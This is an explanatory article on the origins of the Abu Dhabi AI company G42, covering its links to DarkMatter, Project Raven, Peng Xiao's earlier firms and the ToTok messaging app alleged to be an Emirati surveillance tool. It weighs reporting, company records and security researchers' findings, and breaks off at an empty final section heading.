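# DarkMatter, Project Raven, ToTok and the origins of G42 in Abu Dhabi

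## DarkMatter and Project Raven

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It was founded in 2018 and had about 25,000 employees by 2024. Its subsidiaries run data centres, sell data analysis to governments and operate clinics, and its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Officials and members of Congress in Washington have worried for years that G42 could pass American technology to China. Critics also point out that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, once ran a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi cybersecurity company. DarkMatter is tied to Project Raven, a UAE surveillance operation that employed former American intelligence personnel and that Reuters exposed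 in 2019.

### Sheikh Tahnoon and the founding of G42

Sheikh Tahnoon, born in 1968, is a son of the UAE's founder and a younger brother of its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He became deputy national security adviser in 2013, national security adviser in February 2016 and Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi in March 2023. He was still national security adviser and Deputy Ruler in October 2026, when he met David Fialkow, a co-founder of the American venture capital firm General Catalyst (The National, *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow*, 2026).

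His business posts are nearly as important. He chairs the board of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (Adia), according to The National's *Abu Dhabi leaders review Adia progress as it marks 50th year* (2026). Adia is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the Gulf, with assets of about $1.187 trillion. He also chairs the boards of G42 and MGX, an AI investment company whose founding partners include G42. The official announcements collected in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan* record him presiding at meetings of both. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) says he also oversees First Abu Dhabi Bank and the conglomerate International Holding Company. Like many profiles, it lists the state investment group ADQ too, but this is out of date because another fund, L'imad, took over ADQ in January 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance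 of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026).

Accounts differ on who founded G42. The Wire China, a news magazine that examined the company's corporate records in 2023, names Sheikh Tahnoon, while others name Xiao. The money came partly from the state. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, took a stake in 2020 and transferred two information technology companies to G42. Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021.

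Sheikh Tahnoon is responsible for the UAE's security policy and chairs its leading AI company, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell where G42 stops and the state begins. Bill Marczak, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a technology watchdog at the University of Toronto, raised this concern with The Wire China, asking whether a capability that a foreign partner gives to G42 serves only the company or Emirati intelligence too. Sheikh Tahnoon's two roles make the question reasonable but are not enough to answer it.

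### Export licences and the Entity List

American suspicion matters to G42 because the company wants American chips, and the United States controls their export. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for most commercial technology with possible military uses. Its rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfer between parties inside a country, so a chip that reached Abu Dhabi lawfully may need new permission before it goes anywhere else.

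The Entity List names foreign parties that face extra licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). Each entry sets out which items need a licence (for many parties, everything covered by the regulations) and how BIS will judge applications, most often with a presumption of denial. The usual exceptions that let some goods be exported without a licence almost never apply.

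An American company may still deal with a listed party if no controlled item changes hands, though BIS treats any such deal as a red flag. A party can be listed without having broken an export rule. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides on changes to the list, and it can act against conduct that involved no American goods, so a foreign surveillance company that built all its own tools could in principle be listed.

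Under the November 2025 guidance, a listing does not automatically extend to the listed company's parents, subsidiaries or sister companies, provided they are legally separate and do not act as a front for it. On that reading, listing DarkMatter alone would not have covered G42, even if the two were linked. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), in a letter urging the Commerce Department to investigate G42, individually named thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates as candidates for the list, five of them with DarkMatter in their names.

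### DarkMatter as a business

DarkMatter's founder, Faisal al-Bannai, had previously built up Axiom Telecom, a mobile phone reseller. His father was a retired major general in the Dubai police. Al-Bannai opened DarkMatter's offices to foreign journalists in January 2018, and the fullest account of the visit is the Associated Press report *UAE cyber firm DarkMatter slowly steps out of the shadows* (Gambrell, 2018). Al-Bannai said that he had formed the company in 2015 and that it had about 650 employees, most of them at its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, and research centres in China, Finland and Toronto.

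DarkMatter's revenue more than doubled in 2017, to over $400 million, and the company planned to reach 900 staff by the end of 2018, according to The National's *DarkMatter recruits technology veteran Karim Sabbagh as new CEO* (2018). About 80 per cent of the revenue, or roughly $320 million a year, came from UAE government contracts. The article dates the company's founding to 2014 rather than 2015.

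Much of what DarkMatter sold was typical of a security contractor. Its best-known product was a secure smartphone called Katim, Arabic for "silence", which it sold directly to governments and companies. Al-Bannai said that the first run of a few thousand handsets had sold out. DarkMatter also announced a partnership with Microsoft's Gulf arm to provide cybersecurity to public bodies in the region. The new chief executive, Karim Sabbagh, had previously run the satellite operator SES. Later in 2018, DarkMatter Group announced a split into four divisions. One kept the cybersecurity and secure communications work, another advised clients on moving their operations to digital systems, and a third ran education programmes. The fourth, Government Solutions, offered vaguely described "bespoke technologies" to strengthen governments' defence and security.

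Al-Bannai openly said that DarkMatter also sold surveillance. Its subsidiary Pegasus, which Xiao ran, had a "big data" contract with the Dubai police. (The company is unrelated to the spyware of the same name made by the Israeli firm NSO Group.) Al-Bannai suggested that the police might pool hours of surveillance video to track anyone in the emirate. Asked about the ethics, he told Gambrell that DarkMatter chose its clients carefully but left decisions about privacy to them. Activists objected strongly to that arrangement, but it is different from breaking into people's phones and computers, which al-Bannai said the company did not do.

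### The staff and the state

Al-Bannai was also open about hiring former employees of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. He said he hired them for their experience and that "these are not the bad guys". Security companies commonly recruit from intelligence services, so the hiring alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Some accounts of DarkMatter's recruiting were more worrying. Several hackers described aggressive and repeated job offers. An Italian hacker wrote in 2016 that a recruiter acting for the company had described a vast domestic spying infrastructure, which al-Bannai denied.

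The Israeli technology site CTech summarised 2019 reporting by *The New York Times* in *Emirati Spying App Is Linked to Company Employing Former NSO Programmers*, an article prompted by the newspaper's claim that DarkMatter had links to the chat app ToTok. By this account, DarkMatter employed Emirati intelligence officials alongside the former NSA staff. A DarkMatter affiliate also owned a research site in Cyprus where former NSO employees worked, all of them veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA. After a wave of resignations in 2017, NSO had hired a private detective to find out where its people had gone. The presence of Emirati officials is the most telling of these details because it suggests that the state's own intelligence service was operating inside the company, whereas the former American spies could be ordinary hires.

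Sources disagree about how close DarkMatter was to the Emirati government. Al-Bannai called the company entirely privately held and described its government work as "a pure commercial transaction", while CTech calls it an Emirati government company. Al-Bannai would not name his clients, but many observers suspected that they included the Signals Intelligence Agency, the Emirati equivalent of the NSA, which had registered offices in the same Abu Dhabi building. A shared address and a dominant customer would be consistent with either an arm of the state or a well-connected contractor, and the ownership records that might settle the point are not public.

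Al-Bannai's later career shows how much the state trusted him. In November 2019 the UAE combined 25 of its defence manufacturers into a group called Edge, and he spoke at the launch as its managing director (Cranny-Evans, *UAE combines defence manufacturers into new Edge group*, Janes). In 2022 Edge renamed its secure communications unit, Digital14, as Katim, at a ceremony Al-Bannai attended (EDGE Group, *EDGE Rebrands Its Secure Communications Capability As KATIM*, 2022). The Katim name and Al-Bannai's involvement suggest that DarkMatter's phone business ended up inside the national defence group, though this is an inference and the terms of any transfer are unknown.

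### What Reuters alleged

People suspected the UAE of hacking its critics well before Project Raven became public. In the best-known case, Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, worked with security researchers in August 2016 to expose an attempt to break into his iPhone, which he and others blamed on the government. The authorities arrested him in March 2017 over his online posts and later said he was free to hire a lawyer and receive family visits. Marczak told Gambrell that a separate hacking campaign against Mansoor and others, which researchers called Stealth Falcon, also appeared to be the government's work. He said DarkMatter's closeness to the government and the background of its staff "raised flags", in Gambrell's paraphrase, but did not name the company as the attacker.

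In 2019, according to The Wire China, Reuters alleged that DarkMatter had recruited people who used to work in American intelligence to build a surveillance system, and that the system's later targets included opponents of the UAE's government. Several Americans were reportedly among the political targets. Unlike the earlier suspicions, this allegation connected the company, its American recruits and the surveillance of dissidents in a single operation. The Wire China's summary does not specify how much the recruits knew about the system's eventual use when they took the job.

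According to some accounts, former CIA officials were working on Project Raven, and spying on political targets, as early as 2014. If so, the project began no later than DarkMatter did, and possibly a year before al-Bannai says he formed the company. Sheikh Tahnoon was deputy national security adviser at the time. That post placed him near the top of the security establishment that Project Raven served, but it is not evidence that he directed the operation.

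In early 2018, Al-Bannai said that DarkMatter kept no store of undisclosed software flaws and took no part in "offensive hacking", and that the Katim phone showed its interest lay in defence. He added that his staff knew what they were building and would leave if they thought it was "funny stuff". This contradicts the allegation Reuters published a year later, but it is not a response to Reuters' evidence, which he had not yet seen. The argument from the phone is also weak, because a company with 650 employees can sell secure handsets from one office and run a secret programme from another, and most of the people working on the handsets would have no reason to know.

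Even if Reuters is right about Project Raven, that does not mean everything DarkMatter did was espionage. The company also worked with Microsoft, ran education programmes and did digital consulting. Former DarkMatter employees, including engineers and executives who later moved to other Emirati companies, may have had nothing to do with Project Raven.

### Penalties for former employees

The State Department fined former American employees of DarkMatter for violating the Arms Export Control Act, according to a January 2024 letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The department administers this law, which covers military equipment and expertise, separately from the export controls that BIS runs. An American can break it without shipping anything, by providing a controlled service to a foreign government without approval.

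The letter mentions the fines in one sentence, without names, amounts or dates. Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman, signed it while arguing for new restrictions on G42, so he had a motive to mention the fines. A government penalty is still stronger evidence than an anonymous interview. The fines support the claim that Americans at DarkMatter supplied expertise they had no permission to export. They are much weaker evidence of who the targets were, because providing such a service without approval is an offence whether the foreign government uses it against terrorists or journalists.

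Gallagher's next sentence says the State Department had "taken action against DarkMatter", which overstates what happened, because the only penalties the letter mentions fell on individuals. Gallagher complained that the Commerce Department had not done even that much. By the committee's account, BIS had placed no restrictions on DarkMatter, G42 or their affiliates.

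## Peng Xiao's path from Pegasus to G42

Peng Xiao ran DarkMatter's subsidiary Pegasus until 2018 and has run G42 since then. His career is the clearest connection between DarkMatter and G42, and some of the weaker connections involve people who had worked with him.

### From MicroStrategy to Abu Dhabi

According to a 2023 Asia Times summary of his LinkedIn profile, Xiao earned a bachelor's degree at Hawaii Pacific University in 1994 and a master's at George Washington University in 1997. The summary lists him as chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a Virginia software company, from 1999 to 2014, chief executive of Pegasus from 2015 to 2018, and chief executive of G42 from 2018. The MicroStrategy dates probably cover several jobs, since Zonebourse's *Peng Xiao*, an entry in an investor database, lists him as technology chief only in 2013 and 2014.

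MicroStrategy makes software that companies use to search and chart their own data. Xiao led the development of its products, according to *Peng Xiao*, a biography on the website of MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university where he is a founding trustee. Pegasus was a natural next step from that work, though its best-known customer was a police force.

In November 2023 Xiao told a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi that he had come to the country "almost nine years ago", in answer to "a call to action from this nation". Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, also reports that he confirmed giving up American citizenship to become an Emirati. The New York Times had disclosed this two days earlier, in an article that also revealed a classified CIA report on him. Neither Gordon nor Asia Times says when he changed citizenship. The UAE naturalises few foreigners,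 so its decision to naturalise Xiao suggests that its rulers valued him.

Xiao described taking a job at DarkMatter as a "call to action", an odd phrase if the company's ties to the government were purely commercial, as al-Bannai insisted. Xiao may only have been flattering his hosts, but if he meant it literally, he saw the move to Pegasus as service to the state.

Xiao also ran Pax AI, an Abu Dhabi data-mining firm that stored data from the chat app ToTok, according to a 2019 American intelligence assessment. Asia Times gives no dates for that job, so he may have held it alongside another. He later joined the board of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, along with G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* says the two joined after a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World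 Liberty Financial in January 2025.

### What Pegasus sold

Pegasus sold software and supplied staff to gather data from many sources and look for patterns in it. In December 2016 it signed a memorandum of understanding, announced in DarkMatter's *Pegasus* (2016), to provide the Dubai police with a data platform for building tools to solve and prevent crime. TradeArabia's *UAE cyber security firm partners with Dubai Police* reported that the platform could process billions of data points a day. That is a marketing figure, and a "data point" could be anything from a number plate to a row in a spreadsheet. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention rather than a sale, but by early 2018 al-Bannai was telling Gambrell and other reporters about a contract.

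The agreement with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, followed on 29 April 2017, at a Huawei conference on urban security in Dubai. In a press release, DarkMatter (2017) said that the two companies would develop "smart and safe city" products. Huawei would contribute its Public Safety Cloud, a computing service for police agencies, and Pegasus the analysis software. Xiao, quoted as chief executive of Pegasus, called the agreement "a significant step forward". Sun Zhenjian, a Huawei director, spoke of a "Policing Big Data Cloud" that would collect, store and share information. The announcement names no customer or price, so it is weak evidence that the partners ever installed a joint system.

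The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, two years after the Pegasus deal, although congressional investigators had warned about the company in 2012. The Wire China's account of the deal describes Huawei as a company that the American government "had" sanctioned, which could mislead readers about the order of events.

The deal still matters because it shows that concerns about DarkMatter and China overlap. Xiao was working with Huawei on police technology before G42 existed. An American official who disliked G42's use of Huawei equipment in 2023 could trace the relationship back to a DarkMatter company. None of this is evidence that Xiao took part in Project Raven, since nothing Pegasus announced involved hacking.

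### The Chinese subsidiaries

In 2023, The Wire China examined Chinese corporate records for an investigation into this history, partly through the data platform WireScreen. In 2015, the year Xiao joined, Pegasus opened a subsidiary, Pegasus Technology Beijing, with Xiao as executive director. The magazine could not establish what the subsidiary did. Al-Bannai said in 2018 that DarkMatter had a research centre in China. The Beijing company may have been the legal entity for that centre, but that is a guess.

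G42 later opened two Chinese subsidiaries, G42 Shanghai Investment and Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, ran both. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the United States sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil and repress the Uyghurs.

Li Xiaoxu is the only person named as a link between Beijing Qingzi and Pegasus. Li was general manager of Beijing Qingzi and also an officer of Pegasus Technology Beijing, with the title "supervisor". Under Chinese company law, a supervisor monitors a company's directors and managers but does not run the business, so Li's two posts do not establish that the companies shared a management team.

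Five years after Xiao moved to G42, The Wire China still described him as a director of Pegasus Technology Beijing. His entry in the register may have been out of date, or Pegasus may have passed to G42 by then, which would explain why G42's chief executive was a director and a G42 manager was the supervisor. The entry alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but a record of who owned the Beijing company in each year could.

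Most of The Wire China's other findings concern G42's Chinese business. In 2019 G42 invested in the e-commerce company Jollychic and in HeyGears, a 3D printing company in Guangzhou where Xiao was vice-chairman. In 2023 its 42X Fund took a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The magazine also looked at Neuxnet, a messaging venture by two former Huawei executives whose earlier app had supplied technology for ToTok, and reported finding no connection between Neuxnet and G42 or Xiao.

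### Pegasus, Pax AI and Presight

Without a register entry that links two of the names, the evidence that Pegasus became Pax AI, and that Pax AI became Presight, G42's listed data-analysis company, is circumstantial. All three analysed data in Abu Dhabi, and Xiao ran the first two and heads the group that controls the third. A company that changes its name normally keeps its registration number, so the register could show whether two of the names belong to the same company.

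Part of that case is Pax AI's address. A photograph caption in The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* places the company in the Aldar Building, which DarkMatter shared with the Emirati signals intelligence agency. The building is a large office block, so a shared address proves little about ownership. But it would be a bigger coincidence for a firm under Xiao to end up in his former parent company's building than for an unrelated firm to do so.

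Zhou Xiaodong, Presight's chief technology officer in 2023, links the company to Pegasus. The Wire China found that Zhou had worked at both Pegasus and MicroStrategy. Executives often bring trusted engineers with them, so Zhou's career doesn't establish whether Presight inherited Pegasus's business or only hired its people.

The companies also sold similar products. DarkMatter advertised Pegasus's "all-source" data platform in its 2017 press release, and Presight (2023) used the same term for its own platform when announcing its plan to sell shares to the public. The term comes from intelligence work, where it means combining intercepts, images, human reports and whatever else is available. Presight listed its main markets as public services, finance and sports, but Zhou told an interviewer at a police conference that year that "law enforcement is our main pillar". The company was exhibiting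 a laboratory for extracting data from phones and laptops, as well as a robotic police dog.

Presight's account of its own history starts much later than Pegasus. Its chairman, Mansoor Al Mansoori, said in the share announcement that Presight was "initially conceived in 2020", and the timeline in Presight's *Company Overview* begins with its incorporation in 2022. Neither mentions Pegasus or Pax AI.

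Presight reported revenue of $423 million for 2022, up 16 per cent on 2021, which implies about $365 million for 2021. Presight was only incorporated in 2022, so the 2021 revenue must have come from businesses that G42 later placed under it. That revenue is a lot for a venture conceived only a year earlier, and not far short of DarkMatter's total revenue in 2017. Presight may have inherited contracts from an older firm, or it may have won large government orders quickly, since it worked on the UAE's response to COVID-19 and on Expo 2020 in Dubai, which opened in 2021.

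Only Presight's place in the group is firmly documented. Zawya's *Presight AI Holding PLC* lists Group 42 Holding as its parent and Presight AI Technologies among its subsidiaries. It is safest to treat Pegasus, Pax AI and Presight as separate companies with people in common and similar products. One may have succeeded another, but the evidence does not establish this.

### Was DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate"?

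The House Select Committee's January 2024 letter called DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate" of G42. Under American securities rules, an affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The letter was not a securities filing and may have used the word loosely, but a reader at the Commerce Department would reasonably take it to mean a closer connection than G42's chief executive having once worked for DarkMatter.

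Common ownership of G42 and DarkMatter would settle the matter, but it is plausible rather than documented. Sheikh Tahnoon is G42's controlling shareholder, as Gordon notes. The best available claim about DarkMatter comes from BuzzFeed News' 2020 article *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company*, which placed both companies in "an opaque web" linked to him but did not describe any shareholding. Al-Bannai said DarkMatter was entirely privately held, which does not rule out Sheikh Tahnoon, since a sheikh can own shares privately.

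There is better evidence for a transfer of business. Marczak, the Citizen Lab researcher, told the podcast Malicious Life that after Reuters exposed DarkMatter, the Emirati authorities apparently broke it up and sent its units to other companies, and that "it appears" G42 received one of them. His judgement carries weight because he had spent months tracing the companies behind ToTok, but he hedged it and did not name the unit. Pegasus is the obvious candidate because its chief executive had already moved to G42.

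The podcast's host went much further and described G42 as "largely comprised of government hackers", but nothing in Marczak's remarks supports that. Asia Times reported that, according to G42's website, the company began with an AI research team of 30 people, far fewer than DarkMatter employed. The difference suggests that G42 did not start as DarkMatter under a new name, although it could have absorbed one of its units later.

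BuzzFeed News also reported that G42 "shares a number of staff with DarkMatter", but it named only Xiao. According to his LinkedIn profile, he had left Pegasus two years before, so "former staff" would be more accurate, at least in his case. Abu Dhabi has a small pool of experienced data engineers, and some movement between its two most prominent technology companies would have happened even without a corporate tie.

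Xiao's successive jobs are well documented, including in DarkMatter's press releases, and so are Li's two posts in China. Neither fact legally makes two companies affiliates. The committee may have had classified information that justified the term. On the public evidence, it would have been more accurate to write that G42's chief executive came from DarkMatter and that G42 may have taken over part of DarkMatter's business.

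### G42's denials and Xiao's biographies

G42 declined to comment on BuzzFeed News's 2020 article, which noted that the company had previously denied any connection with DarkMatter. The denial is available here only in that paraphrase. Read literally, it is hard to defend, since Xiao had run a DarkMatter subsidiary for about three years. It could still be true if G42 meant that DarkMatter held no shares in it and had no say in how it was run.

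In later replies, G42 avoided the subject. When The Wire China asked about its findings in 2023, the company praised its record on responsible AI and said the response from clients had been "overwhelmingly positive". It answered the House committee on 11 January 2024, a date given in AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). G42's *Statement on the New York Times article* "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government and its military industries, but it did not mention DarkMatter, Pegasus or Xiao's past. The company evidently thought the accusation it had to answer was about China. The statement also dated G42's policy of not engaging with Chinese companies to 2022, which is hard to reconcile with its fund's purchase of ByteDance shares the following year.

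Xiao's official biographies leave Pegasus out. His MBZUAI biography and M42's *Peng Xiao*, on the website of the G42 healthcare company whose board he chairs, cover MicroStrategy and G42 but nothing in between. Profiles in the business press, such as Gulf Business' *Peng Xiao* and Business Today Middle East's *Peng Xiao, Group CEO, G42* (2026), also go straight from MicroStrategy to G42, often in nearly the same words. Reporters found the Pegasus job on Xiao's LinkedIn profile, so he was not hiding it. But the MBZUAI and M42 biographies give no dates for his time at MicroStrategy, so a reader who relied on them would not notice that about three years were missing.

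## ToTok and Pax AI

ToTok, which was unrelated to TikTok, was a free app for messaging and for voice and video calls, released in 2019. American officials called it an Emirati spying tool. Filings in Abu Dhabi listed Group 42 as its only registered shareholder. Unlike Xiao's former job at Pegasus, this shareholding ties G42 itself to an alleged surveillance operation.

### Why the app spread

In 2019 only two companies, Etisalat and Du, both state-controlled, had licences to sell internet calls in the UAE, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020*. The country had banned Viber and FaceTime since 2013, and it blocked WhatsApp's voice calls soon after they appeared in 2015. People risked prison or a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $544,000) if they got round the blocks with a virtual private network, which disguises where internet traffic is going. *Freedom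 on the Net 2020* adds that WhatsApp and Skype calls still worked over Wi-Fi and fixed lines. The Associated Press's *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*, reported from Abu Dhabi, says they did not work at all, and people who reviewed ToTok in Apple's store made the same complaint.

Nearly all of the UAE's 9.4 million residents came from other countries, so free calls home mattered a lot to them. Emirati media promoted ToTok as the way to make those calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool* (2019). By December the app had more than 10 million installs, according to a figure from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Slashdot's *Google Confirms It Again Removed Alleged Spying Tool ToTok From Google Play* (2020). Engadget's *Messaging app ToTok is reportedly a spying tool for the UAE* (2019) reported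 that most users lived in the UAE, though demand was also rising in the United States.

Giacomo Ziani, ToTok's Italian co-founder, told the Associated Press that the telecoms regulator had approved the app quickly because a small newcomer would take less business from Etisalat and Du than the big foreign apps would. Lovin's *ToTok Is BACK In The UAE But Only For Certain People* reports that the founders also described it as a pilot project that complied with existing rules. This explains the app's launch better than it explains why the regulator left it alone once millions of users were calling for free at the two operators' expense. The app's value to the intelligence services could explain that, as could favouritism towards a company with well-connected owners.

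### The New York Times report and the removals

On 22 December 2019 The New York Times reported that the Emirati government used ToTok "to try to track every conversation, movement, relationship, appointment, sound and image" of its users, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Alleged Emirati Spy App Returns to Google Play Store*. The newspaper relied on American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and on its own investigation. The words "to try to" describe an aim, but some summaries, including DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019), left them out.

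Breej Holding published ToTok in Apple's App Store. The Times called it "most likely a front company" affiliated with DarkMatter. In the passage that security researcher Patrick Wardle later quoted, the newspaper based this on a technical analysis and interviews with security experts, and did not cite the classified assessment. The Times also linked ToTok to Pax AI, Xiao's data-mining firm, according to CTech. The link to DarkMatter was damaging because the FBI was investigating the company for possible cybercrimes, according to Fortune (2019).

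Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores shortly before the article appeared. Apple told Fortune that it was investigating, while Google cited a "policy issue" without naming the policy. An unnamed diplomat told the Associated Press that American embassy and consular staff in the UAE did not receive orders to delete the app from government phones until after the article came out.

Google restored the app on the first weekend of January 2020, while Apple was still investigating and had not restored it. The new version had a dialog box asking users to authorise syncing their contacts, according to The National, which suggests that Google had objected to how ToTok explained its use of the address book. Google removed the app again on 14 February, according to Engadget's *Google pulls alleged UAE spying app ToTok from the Play Store, again* (2020).

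### What Wardle found in the app

Wardle, who had once worked for the NSA, examined the iPhone version at the newspaper's request. Wardle (2019) described each step in *Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business* and posted the decrypted app and the captured traffic so that others could check them. Apple encrypts the apps it distributes, which makes them hard to inspect, so he installed ToTok on a jailbroken iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed. He routed the phone's traffic through his own computer. ToTok rejected connections that did not carry the certificate it expected, a common precaution, so he disabled that check and read what the phone sent. He then extracted a readable copy of the app to look at its code.

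If the user granted access to contacts, the app tried to upload the whole address book. Each entry in the captured upload had fields for names, phone numbers, email addresses, employer, job title, birthday and notes. Wardle acknowledged that ToTok could defend the upload as a way to connect users with friends, though an app can do that with phone numbers alone.

If the user allowed access to location, the app sent exact coordinates when it requested the local weather. The sample coordinates had six decimal places, precise to about 11 centimetres, whereas a forecast requires only the town. The request went to what looks like a weather company's server, separate from ToTok's main one. Wardle did not establish who ran it, so his capture does not prove that ToTok's operator received the coordinates.

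Suppose an accountant in Dubai gives ToTok access to her contacts and location, and the operator receives her coordinates. The operator could then learn about her and people she knows without reading any messages. Her address book includes "Yusuf, lawyer", who has never installed ToTok or agreed to share his data. Two other users have saved the same number, one under "brother" and the other with a human rights group in the employer field. By matching the number across the three uploads, the operator learns Yusuf's profession, a sibling's identity and a political interest. The accountant opens the app most mornings in one place and most nights in another, which reveals where she works and lives. If the sibling's phone sends coordinates from the same café as hers within ten minutes, they have probably met.

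Wardle could not say whether the operator could also read messages. He saw the app apparently encrypt and compress an image before uploading it, but he did not determine whether the operator had the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company carrying a message cannot read it. In its privacy policy, ToTok promised heavy encryption of stored data, which is a weaker protection because a company can encrypt its servers and keep the keys. The policy also allowed ToTok to share personal data with "group companies" and state bodies, according to a French-language paper from the École de Guerre Économique, a business school in Paris.

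File paths, class names and a server address all pointed to YeeCall, an existing calling app, and Wardle concluded that ToTok consisted largely of its code. He thought Breej might have licensed the code or hired YeeCall to adapt it. That would be an ordinary way to build an app quickly, although in 2024 the House Select Committee listed YeeCall's Beijing company as a candidate for sanctions.

Wardle found no exploit, backdoor or malware, and wrote that ToTok "simply does what it claims to do". His examination was too brief to fully support that conclusion. He called it a basic triage, limited by time, of an app larger than 25 megabytes, and he worked mainly from the app's traffic and text embedded in its code. He could have missed a function that never ran during his test.

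Wardle considered the alleged scheme clever because it used no malware. A government that blocks rival apps and offers a free substitute can collect contacts, chats and locations with its users' consent, then pick out a few people for expensive, targeted hacking. He cited Reuters' account of Project Raven as an example of such hacking, but offered no evidence that ToTok data had guided a Raven operation. The blocks on WhatsApp and FaceTime predate ToTok by years, so the government is unlikely to have imposed them to create a market for it.

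### Marczak and the company records

Marczak, the Citizen Lab researcher, investigated who owned ToTok and published his findings in January 2020 as *A Breej Too Far*. Apple's store listed the developer as Breej Holding, while Google's listed ToTok Pte., a Singapore company. Marczak told the Malicious Life podcast, in Cybereason's *ToTok, Part 2*, that the mismatch made him curious. He traced Breej to Abu Dhabi Global Market, a business zone in the emirate with its own commercial law and a public company register.

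The register's entries for ToTok and Breej disappeared after the spying allegations. They came back on 31 December 2019, after an Associated Press reporter asked about them, and a spokeswoman blamed a "data migration" problem. The restored records listed Group 42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder. Ziani said there was another substantial investor, whom he would not name. Both statements could be true if the second investor held its interest through G42 or under a private agreement, but then the register would not show everyone with an interest in ToTok.

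Marczak went through the directors of three companies and found someone close to Sheikh Tahnoon at each:

| Company | Sole director | Connection to Sheikh Tahnoon, according to Marczak |
|---|---|---|
| Group 42 | Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi | Public relations manager of his office |
| Breej Holding | Hassan al-Rumaithi | Adopted son |
| ToTok Technology | Osama al-Ahdali | Executive at Royal Group, his company |

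The names come from the filings, but the family and business connections depend on Marczak's research. For al-Rumaithi, he matched the birthday in a voter registration record to that of a martial arts fighter of the same name, whom news articles described as the sheikh's adopted son. A shared name and birthday could be a coincidence, but it is much less likely that all three directors would have connections to the same man by chance.

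Marczak told Cybereason that ToTok's developers first called the app "Group 42 IM", and he thought the same team had probably worked under both names. Ziani's LinkedIn profile listed him as a marketing and communications manager at Group 42 before he co-founded ToTok. The other co-founder, Long Ruan, had spent four years at YeeCall, the last two as chief operations officer. Marczak describes Group 42 and Breej as separate companies, and it was the app that changed its name, so the podcast's narrator is wrong to say that Group 42 changed its name to Breej.

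According to Marczak, Sheikh Tahnoon had a history with surveillance software before ToTok. In 2012, someone targeted an Emirati activist with spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team, and the spyware connected back to the sheikh's offices. Leaked documents later showed that an entity he headed had bought licences to spy on 1,000 people at once. This history makes the allegation about ToTok more believable, but it doesn't show what happened to the app's data in 2019.

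These findings also complicate the Times' description of Breej. The ownership evidence points to G42 and people around Sheikh Tahnoon, and no filing in these accounts names DarkMatter as an owner. There is still a link to DarkMatter through Xiao and the DarkMatter unit that Marczak believes G42 took over. But if G42 owned ToTok outright, there was less need for a DarkMatter front.

### The denials

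Ziani told the Associated Press that ToTok did not collect data from conversations and asked for the same access to phones as other messaging apps. He blamed the criticism on professional jealousy and trade tensions between the United States and China, but provided no evidence. Android Central's *ToTok returns to the Google Play Store despite security concerns* quoted another statement in which he called the spying claim a "baseless accusation". The article also reported journalist Kim Zetter's allegation that ToTok had tried to bribe reporters for favourable coverage.

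Ziani also cited Wardle's finding that the app did only what it claimed, but left out the next sentence, about the "genius of the whole mass surveillance operation". Wardle told Cybereason that ToTok had taken the quotation out of context and that this made it look guiltier. Ziani weakened his denial more by saying that he had not known about the backers' ties to Emirati intelligence and still did not. That may well have been true, but someone who does not know who the backers are cannot vouch for what they did with the data.

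The Telecommunications Regulatory Authority responded on 27 December that Emirati law prohibits "any kind of data breach and unlawful interception", according to The National's *UAE laws prohibit data breach, TRA says in response to Totok issue*. In the text that Zawya published, the regulator said it applied strict privacy standards to all certified apps, including ToTok. Gulf News' *UAE law strictly prohibits espionage, TRA responds to ToTok allegations* reported that it also called espionage a crime. These are statements about the law, and a ban on unlawful interception does not rule out interception that the state has authorised. The regulator was also not neutral, because its chairman, Major General Talal Hamid Belhoul, ran Dubai's State Security Department as well, according to Freedom House.

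G42 told the Associated Press that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever," and did not answer further questions. This may be the denial that BuzzFeed News paraphrased later in 2020. The word "whatsoever" makes it hard to read as a statement about shareholdings alone. G42 did not dispute its stake in ToTok in the statement.

### What only the classified assessment supports

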